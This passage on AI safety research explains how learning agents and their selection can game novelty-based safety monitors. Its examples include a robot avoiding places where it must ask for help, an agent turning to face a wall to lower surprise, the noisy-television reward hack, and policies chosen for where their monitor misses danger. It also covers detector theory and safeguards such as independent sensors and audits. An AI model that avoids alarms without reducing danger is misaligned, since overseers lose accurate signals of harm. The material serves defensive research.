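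Avoiding the south corridor may lower even the robot's own total score over time. If 20 answers would teach it to manage the corridor alone, it would lose 80 points by asking and recover them within 80 trips. But an agent trained to maximize the score of each trip separately will never give up points on one trip to gain more on later ones. The robot will make few requests because it stays away from places where it needs help, and the engineers may wrongly conclude that it has become self-sufficient.

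Letting the agent decide when to ask creates another problem, because its estimates of risk are least reliable in the unfamiliar places where it most needs advice. If the agent loses 20 points for getting stuck and 4 for asking, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of getting stuck is above 20%. An agent that wrongly estimates the chance at 5% will drive on without asking.

Help can also be too attractive. Suppose a remote operator always completes the delivery for the full 10 points, while the robot would earn 6 by itself. If the penalty for a request is 3 points, the robot gains by driving into an unfamiliar aisle and waiting for the operator. A penalty of 4 would remove this incentive. But on a route where the robot earns 8 by itself, the neutral penalty is 2, and a penalty of 4 would make it avoid requests. No single penalty is neutral on every route, and setting the right one for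 every state would require already knowing how well the robot performs there by itself.

The same choice arises with the pessimistic imitator. Cohen and colleagues point out that engineers can choose how to score a plan in which the agent stops partway to ask for help. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, a score of 0 treats a request as the worst possible outcome, much like the HALT state in offline pessimism. They note that this score would encourage the agent to act whenever its KL limit allows. It would also favour plans that pass through states where the plausible models agree. This is safe if one of the models is right, but an agent with an imperfect ensemble might favour states where all the networks are wrong in the same way.

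Plaut and colleagues treat regret and the number of requests for help as separate goals, rather than penalizing requests, because it is unclear how to trade one against the other. Their agent never observes its reward, and a fixed rule decides when it asks, so it cannot learn to avoid requests. But the incentive to avoid them would return if engineers put the same rule around an agent trained for reward and penalized it for requests. That agent could not change the rule, but it would still choose which states the rule applies to.

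These incentives follow from how the rewards add up, and neither research group tested them experimentally. The random requests in Plaut and colleagues' method could be a partial safeguard. If the robot has to ask on 1% of steps wherever it is, it cannot avoid those requests by changing its route, and the answers show how often it disagrees with the mentor when it would not otherwise have asked. But the answers provide no information about a corridor that the robot has stopped using.

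## When a monitor counts as gamed

When a robot's alarms become rarer, the robot may have become safer, or it may have moved to dangers that its monitor misses. A monitor is *gamed* when behaviour is selected in a way that changes the novelty score without improving what the score stands for. This selection can happen in training, in an agent's planning, or when engineers choose between finished policies.

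The definition only works if the engineers say beforehand what the score is meant to indicate. Suppose a robot stops using an unfamiliar but harmless aisle, so its trips become more familiar but no safer. That counts as gaming if the engineers treat the score as a sign of danger, but not if they only want to know how unfamiliar the robot's surroundings are.

Engineers can look for gaming by training one robot with the score and another without it, then comparing their alarms and damage. The table shows three possible results, each per 1,000 trips.

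| | Trips with an alarm | Trips with a damaged parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the score | 50 | 10 |
| Trained with the score, result A | 10 | 2 |
| Trained with the score, result B | 10 | 10 |
| Trained with the score, result C | 10 | 8 |

In result A, damage fell as much as alarms did. In result B, training removed the alarms without reducing damage, and in result C, damage fell much less than alarms did. The damage figures have to come from a source other than the monitor, such as an inspection at the packing station. The test also needs many trips when damage is rare. Each robot would have to make about 18,000 before the difference between 10 and 8 was twice its standard error.

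### Four cases

An agent is not gaming a monitor if it avoids alarms by avoiding a danger that the monitor correctly signals. The surprise-minimizing agent that Fickinger and colleagues tested did this when it kept clear of the cars in Freeway.

An agent may also avoid alarms while the danger remains. The same kind of agent did something similar when it turned from the flashing lights to face a wall, which reduced its surprise although the lights were still there. If the lights had been a fire, the agent would have lost sight of it without putting it out. The reward was the same in both environments, so nobody could tell from the reward alone whether the agent would game it.

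In the third case, engineers choose among policies by their alarm records, and nobody intends to game the monitor. Suppose policy A gets into danger on 20 trips in 1,000, and the monitor detects 18 of them. Policy B gets into danger on 30 trips in 1,000, but in places where the monitor detects only 6 of them. If there are no false alarms, engineers who prefer fewer alarms will choose policy B, which gets into danger 50% more often. This differs from choosing the luckiest of 20 equally good policies, because both records reflect the policies' true alarm rates, so more testing would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong choice.

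Finally, an agent may use a model of the monitor to choose its actions. A robot that plans with a model trained on its log may learn to predict when it will have to stop, because the log includes the stops that followed alarms. Its planner can then choose a route with few predicted alarms. This isn't always gaming, since a robot that predicts an alarm on an oily patch might slow down and cross it safely.

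An agent with a model of the monitor can respond to a new alarm rule before any retraining, if it can learn about the rule. A policy that engineers chose for its alarm record will behave as before until someone retrains or replaces it. Changing only the rule is therefore a way to tell these two cases apart.

### The argument and its objections

The argument that monitors can be gamed has four premises:

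1. Selection depends on the novelty score.
2. The score is an imperfect sign of danger.
3. The agent can reach states where the score is low and the danger is high.
4. Selection finds those states.

Training can select for low scores even when the reward does not include the score. If an alarm stops the robot and an undelivered parcel earns nothing, a route worth 6 points per delivery with alarms on 20% of trips earns 4.8 on average, so training will favour routes with fewer alarms. Engineers may object to the first premise because they never reward low scores, but this objection succeeds only if alarms do not affect the reward during training and nobody considers them when choosing a policy.

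A score can also be imperfect without an agent being able to game it. If a monitor raised an alarm in every dangerous state and in many harmless ones, an agent that avoided all alarms would be inefficient but safe. The argument therefore requires missed detections. Current monitors do miss dangers. On the simulated robot arm, even the best detector failed to give timely warning of about a third of the preventable drops.

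The most serious objection to the third premise is that an agent must reach such states through real dynamics. Someone attacking an image classifier can set every pixel to any value, but a robot has to drive somewhere and point its camera. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ possible black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels. A robot that can stand in a million places, face 360 directions and encounter 1,000 kinds of lighting will see fewer than $2^{39}$ of them. A monitor could misjudge almost every possible image and still be right about every image the robot can see.

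Given this objection, the existence of bad inputs does not by itself show that a robot's monitor is gamed. However, the argument requires only one reachable state that the monitor misjudges, and that state can be as ordinary as the fire door the robot scrapes on every trip. Real dynamics probably also provide less protection with language-model agents, which have much more control over their inputs because they can write files and messages that they later read.

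Selection may also miss the states where the monitor is wrong. If a robot happens on a way to avoid alarms once in 10,000 trips, 1,000 training trips have only about a 10% chance of including it, while a million will include it about 100 times. Real safety may also be easier to learn than a way around the monitor. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender, for example, only the more accurate learners caused extra drift. But offline training has led agents to edge-of-reach states simply because errors there were never corrected. An objection that depends on weak learners or short training applies less as learners improve and training gets longer.

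### The noisy television

The clearest experiment on optimizing a novelty score comes from research on curiosity, where training raises the score instead of lowering it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents for failing to predict what they would observe next. The reward was

$$r_t=\big\|f(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\big\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ summarizes an observation and $f$ predicts the next summary from the current observation and action. This is a dynamics residual. It tends to be large where the agent has little experience, so the researchers used it as a sign that the agent still had something to learn.

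One test took place in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earned one point for reaching the goal. Agents trained on that point alone never found the goal. With the curiosity reward added, they typically learned to reach it every time.

The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an extra action that switched it to a random channel. The television distracted the agents and made learning far slower, though some eventually reached the goal consistently.

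Prediction error was the wrong target because some errors never go away. If the television has eight equally likely channels, even a perfect model can only give each a probability of 1/8. If surprise is measured as the negative logarithm of that probability, every button press earns $\ln 8\approx 2.1$, while walking down a familiar corridor earns almost nothing. Burda and colleagues point out that even with a perfect model, such an agent will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy.

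The size of this permanent reward can be calculated in a later test world, from *Curiosity-Critic* (2026). Each cell in half of a 30-by-30 grid shows 200 random bits, redrawn on every visit. The best prediction for each bit is 0.5, so the error there can never fall below $\sqrt{200}\times 0.5\approx 7.07$. The researchers judged agents by how well their models predicted the 450 cells in the other half, a measure that watching noise cannot improve.

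*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) calls watching the television reward hacking, because it keeps the prediction error high without giving the agent useful information. All four premises held in this experiment, with learning in place of safety. The reward depended on the error, the error was an imperfect sign that there was something to learn, the agent could reach the television, and training led it there. No agent needed a model of its own reward. But Burda and colleagues had not seen the problem in their games and built the television to demonstrate it, so the experiment doesn't show how common such traps are.

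### Later remedies

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error. The model may have seen few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack information or be too simple, or training may have failed to find the best available model. Only the first is a sign of novelty. The paper's remedy is random network distillation, in which one network learns to imitate a fixed random one. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, so the target is deterministic, and a network of the same design could in principle match it. The method often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are rare.

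This removes randomness from the target but not from the images. A television that keeps showing new pictures still supplies unfamiliar inputs, and Fickinger and colleagues found that flashing lights in a grid world distracted agents using random network distillation. They also derive that an agent seeking the most varied observations spends time in each state in proportion to $e^{h}$, where $h$ is the entropy of the observations there. If the entropy is 5 nats in a noisy room and zero in a dark one, the agent would spend about 148 times as long in the noisy room.

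Another remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to predict both the next observation and the variance of its own error. The reward is the squared error minus a multiple of the predicted variance. In one test, an image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary network kept giving larger rewards for the random pairs, while the network that predicted variance learned to reward both kinds about equally. In grid worlds with four or six rooms and no television, agents explored well whether or not they subtracted the noise. When the researchers added a television that the agent could control, only the agent that subtracted noise still explored much of the grid.

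An agent can also earn reward by improving its predictions. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use one network to predict the environment and another to estimate how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The reward is the fall in the logarithm of the error. In the table, the squared error in a new corridor has just fallen from 4 to 2, while the error at the television, which is all noise, stays at 9.

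| Basis of the reward | New corridor | Television |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 9 |
| Squared error minus predicted noise | 2 | 0 |
| Fall in the logarithm of the error | 0.69 | 0 |

The zeros in the table assume accurate estimates, which take time to learn. Hou and colleagues note that many earlier methods need a lot of data before they can filter out noise, so noise dominates early exploration. Their own agent explored more of a maze and scored higher in Atari games than the alternatives, but they still describe robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) adds that even with methods designed to resist randomness, noise can still trap agents when it depends on their actions.

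A monitor that uses a dynamics residual has the same four sources of error. If training penalized the residual, a robot might always avoid a harmless but unpredictable television, but it would receive no penalty for a predictable scrape against a fire door.

### Detectors and chosen inputs

The television was a general distraction that the researchers had not tailored to any particular detector. Detectors tested on fixed inputs have often failed when someone who knew the detector chose the inputs. Theory helps explain why they fail and what a detector would need in order to do better.

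*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) compares two ways of handling altered inputs. A classifier must label every input, whereas a detector may reject an input instead. A detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the original input correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each version within $\epsilon$ of it. Tramèr proves that a detector robust at distance $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust at distance $\epsilon/2$, even though rejecting an input sounds much easier than labelling it.

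For example, a detector is robust at distance 4, and someone alters a photograph of a clear corridor by a distance of 2. The detector rejects the altered photograph. The new classifier searches all images within 2 of the altered photograph for one that the detector accepts, and copies its label. At least one such image exists, because the original is within that distance. Any image the search finds is at most 2 + 2 = 4 from the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. The new classifier therefore labels the altered photograph "clear".

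The search would take far too long in practice, but it needs no new training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power. A remarkable claim about a detector therefore implies a remarkable claim about a classifier. Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One detector had a reported accuracy of 75% at a given distance, which implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that distance. The best known classifier had 30% accuracy there. The main reason for such claims was that most of the researchers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks.

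Conversely, a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be converted into a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$, though the detector may reject some unaltered inputs. Methods with proven robustness fit this pattern closely. One detector had a proven accuracy of 37% at a given distance, and a separately developed classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% at half that distance.

These results support the premise that scores are imperfect, especially if someone can alter a robot's sensor readings directly. They are less informative about a robot that can only drive around. The proof uses every input within a certain distance, including images that no place in the building could produce, which a monitor does not need to handle. It also requires a true measure of distance, in which the direct distance between two inputs is never longer than a route through a third. It isn't obvious how to define one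 for whole trajectories.

### Abstaining on a batch of inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a positive result for test inputs that an adversary can make arbitrarily different from the training data. The learner may abstain on any input, and it sees all the unlabelled test inputs before deciding where to abstain.

It is essential to examine states as a batch, because an agent can exploit the same error repeatedly. If an adversary finds one input that a classifier gets wrong, it can submit that input a thousand times, and each copy will look acceptable on its own. Similarly, a policy can settle in one state that the monitor misjudges. A monitor that scores one state at a time will miss the repetition, but the repeated visits form a suspicious cluster in the batch.

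The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier on labelled data. It then looks for a second classifier that agrees with the first on all the training data but disagrees with it on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test batch, counting only inputs Rejectron has not yet rejected. If it finds one, it rejects the inputs on which the two disagree and searches again.

The algorithm can't stop while the classifier is wrong on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the batch, because the true rule would then be one of the rules it searches for. It needs at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds, since each round rejects more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the batch. It also rarely rejects ordinary inputs, because all the rules it uses agree on the training data.

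Let $d$ be the *VC dimension* of the set of possible rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. With $n$ training inputs, $n$ test inputs and a failure probability of $\delta$, Goldwasser and colleagues set

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the accepted errors make up at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the batch, and the algorithm would reject at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of ordinary inputs. If $d$ is 10 and $\delta$ is 1%, $\epsilon$ is about 6% for 100,000 inputs of each kind and 2% for a million. No method can do much better in the worst case. The guarantee holds even if the adversary knows the classifier and the algorithm. The limit on errors also holds for every possible batch, so it would still apply to an agent that had learned from earlier audits, as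 long as the algorithm ran again on each new batch.

In an experiment with handwritten letters, the researchers imitated a spammer by filling the test set with copies of letters that the classifier misread. A simplified version of the method, which ignores the training labels, stayed accurate and rejected most of the copies.

The guarantee has several costs:

- The verdict comes only after the agent has visited the states in the batch.
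- The rule that separates safe states from dangerous ones must stay the same. If a floor became slippery without looking any different, the guarantee would fail.
- There is no fixed limit on how much of the new data the algorithm may reject. When the robot raises its share of trips south from 5% to 60%, the rejection rate could rise by up to 55 percentage points.
- The set of possible rules must be fairly simple. A neural network that reads camera images has a much larger $d$ than 10 and would need far more data.

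### Deciding one step at a time

A robot that must decide immediately cannot wait for a batch of inputs. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a model in which inputs arrive one by one and an adversary may insert its own inputs among the ordinary ones. The learner predicts a label or abstains. Every wrong prediction counts against it, but an abstention counts against it only if the input was ordinary.

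Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) show in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* that if a learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs and $d$ is 10, it can get through a million inputs with at most 480 mistakes and an average of at most two needless abstentions, however many inputs the adversary injects. A learner that doesn't know the distribution has to trade mistakes against needless abstentions. If the adversary plans its injections in advance, the learner can balance the two at roughly $\sqrt{dT}$ each over $T$ inputs, or about 3,200 in this example, ignoring constants. The paper also proves that no learner can do substantially better in the worst case.

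An agent that reacts to its monitor is more like an adversary that adapts to the learner's earlier decisions. Blanchard and colleagues get nearly the same trade-off for adaptive adversaries if the set of rules has extra structure, as linear rules do. But they assume that ordinary inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, which isn't true of a robot's observations.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) applies abstention to an agent whose actions affect its later states. The agent learns from an expert's recorded states and actions in one environment, then has to act in another where the transitions may be completely different. It also gets recordings of the states the expert visited in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions there.

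The method picks a policy that matches all the expert's recorded actions, along with a small set of *validators*, other policies that match them equally well. The agent follows its policy and stops when a validator would act differently. Goel and colleagues prove that the agent will rarely stop in the original environment, and that in the new one it will do almost as well as the expert until it stops. With 1,000 candidate policies, a million recordings from each environment and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the chance of stopping in the original environment is at most about 10%.

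This requires an expert who has already worked in the new building. The guarantee also assumes that stopping does no harm, which may not be true for a robot halfway across a conveyor belt. It applies to a policy that matches the expert's recordings, so it would no longer hold if further training changed the policy to avoid stops.

### Safeguards

One premise is that the score is imperfect. A better detector would reduce the score's errors, but the results above suggest that it will need more data, a batch of inputs or permission to abstain often. The table compares safeguards that address the other premises.

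| Safeguard | Premise it weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the score out of training and model selection | Selection depends on the score | Engineers cannot use alarms to improve the policy |
| Sensors the agent cannot influence | The agent can reach states where the score is low and the danger is high | Equipment and blind spots |
| Auditing where the agent goes | Selection finds those states | Inspection work and delay |

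Keeping the score out of training is easy in a simulator, where engineers can switch off the alarm's response while the robot learns. In a real building, they would have to let the robot continue into danger or accept that each stop affects its reward. They would also have to give up the penalties that keep offline policies away from poorly known actions, because those penalties are novelty scores.

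A compromise is to train with one score and monitor with another. Suppose each score misses 10% of dangerous states, and training has moved the robot towards those the training score misses. If the two scores' errors are independent, the monitor will still detect 90% of those states. If the errors are identical, it will detect none. The errors of two networks trained on the same log are likely to be somewhere in between.

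Removing an agent's incentive to avoid alarms does not prevent it from avoiding them, since it may still do so incidentally. The robot might prefer a route on which the monitor works poorly just because the route is short. Krueger and colleagues make this distinction between incentive and behaviour for incentives in general.

An agent cannot influence a sensor if it can change the reading only by changing what the sensor measures. A robot can influence a camera mounted on it by turning away from a hazard. A ceiling camera or an inspection of parcels at the packing station is much better. Fixed sensors can also detect changes in places the robot never visits, which would otherwise require probing. But if ceiling cameras cover 80% of the floor and selection still depends on their alarms, dangerous behaviour may move to the other 20%. No sensor will make a familiar scrape look unfamiliar, so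 the monitor also needs some measure of harm.

An audit compares the states a policy visits with those in the reference data, and people inspect a sample. It can reveal that selection has found a misjudged state, but it does not prevent this. If such a state accounts for 0.1% of the reference data and 30% of the new policy's visits, a random sample of 200 visits will include about 60 to that state, while a sample from the old policy would usually have included none. A policy that exploits many rare mistakes is harder to detect. Inspectors need to examine 299 random trips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a problem that occurs on 1% of trips, and they also have to recognize it.

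Audits come too late to prevent irreversible harm, so an open lift shaft also needs a barrier. They will also flag many legitimate changes of route, which someone has to rule out. If engineers then use audit results to choose the next policy, they are selecting on the audit as they once selected on the alarms. They can reduce this problem by keeping some inspections only for measuring harm, not for choosing between policies.
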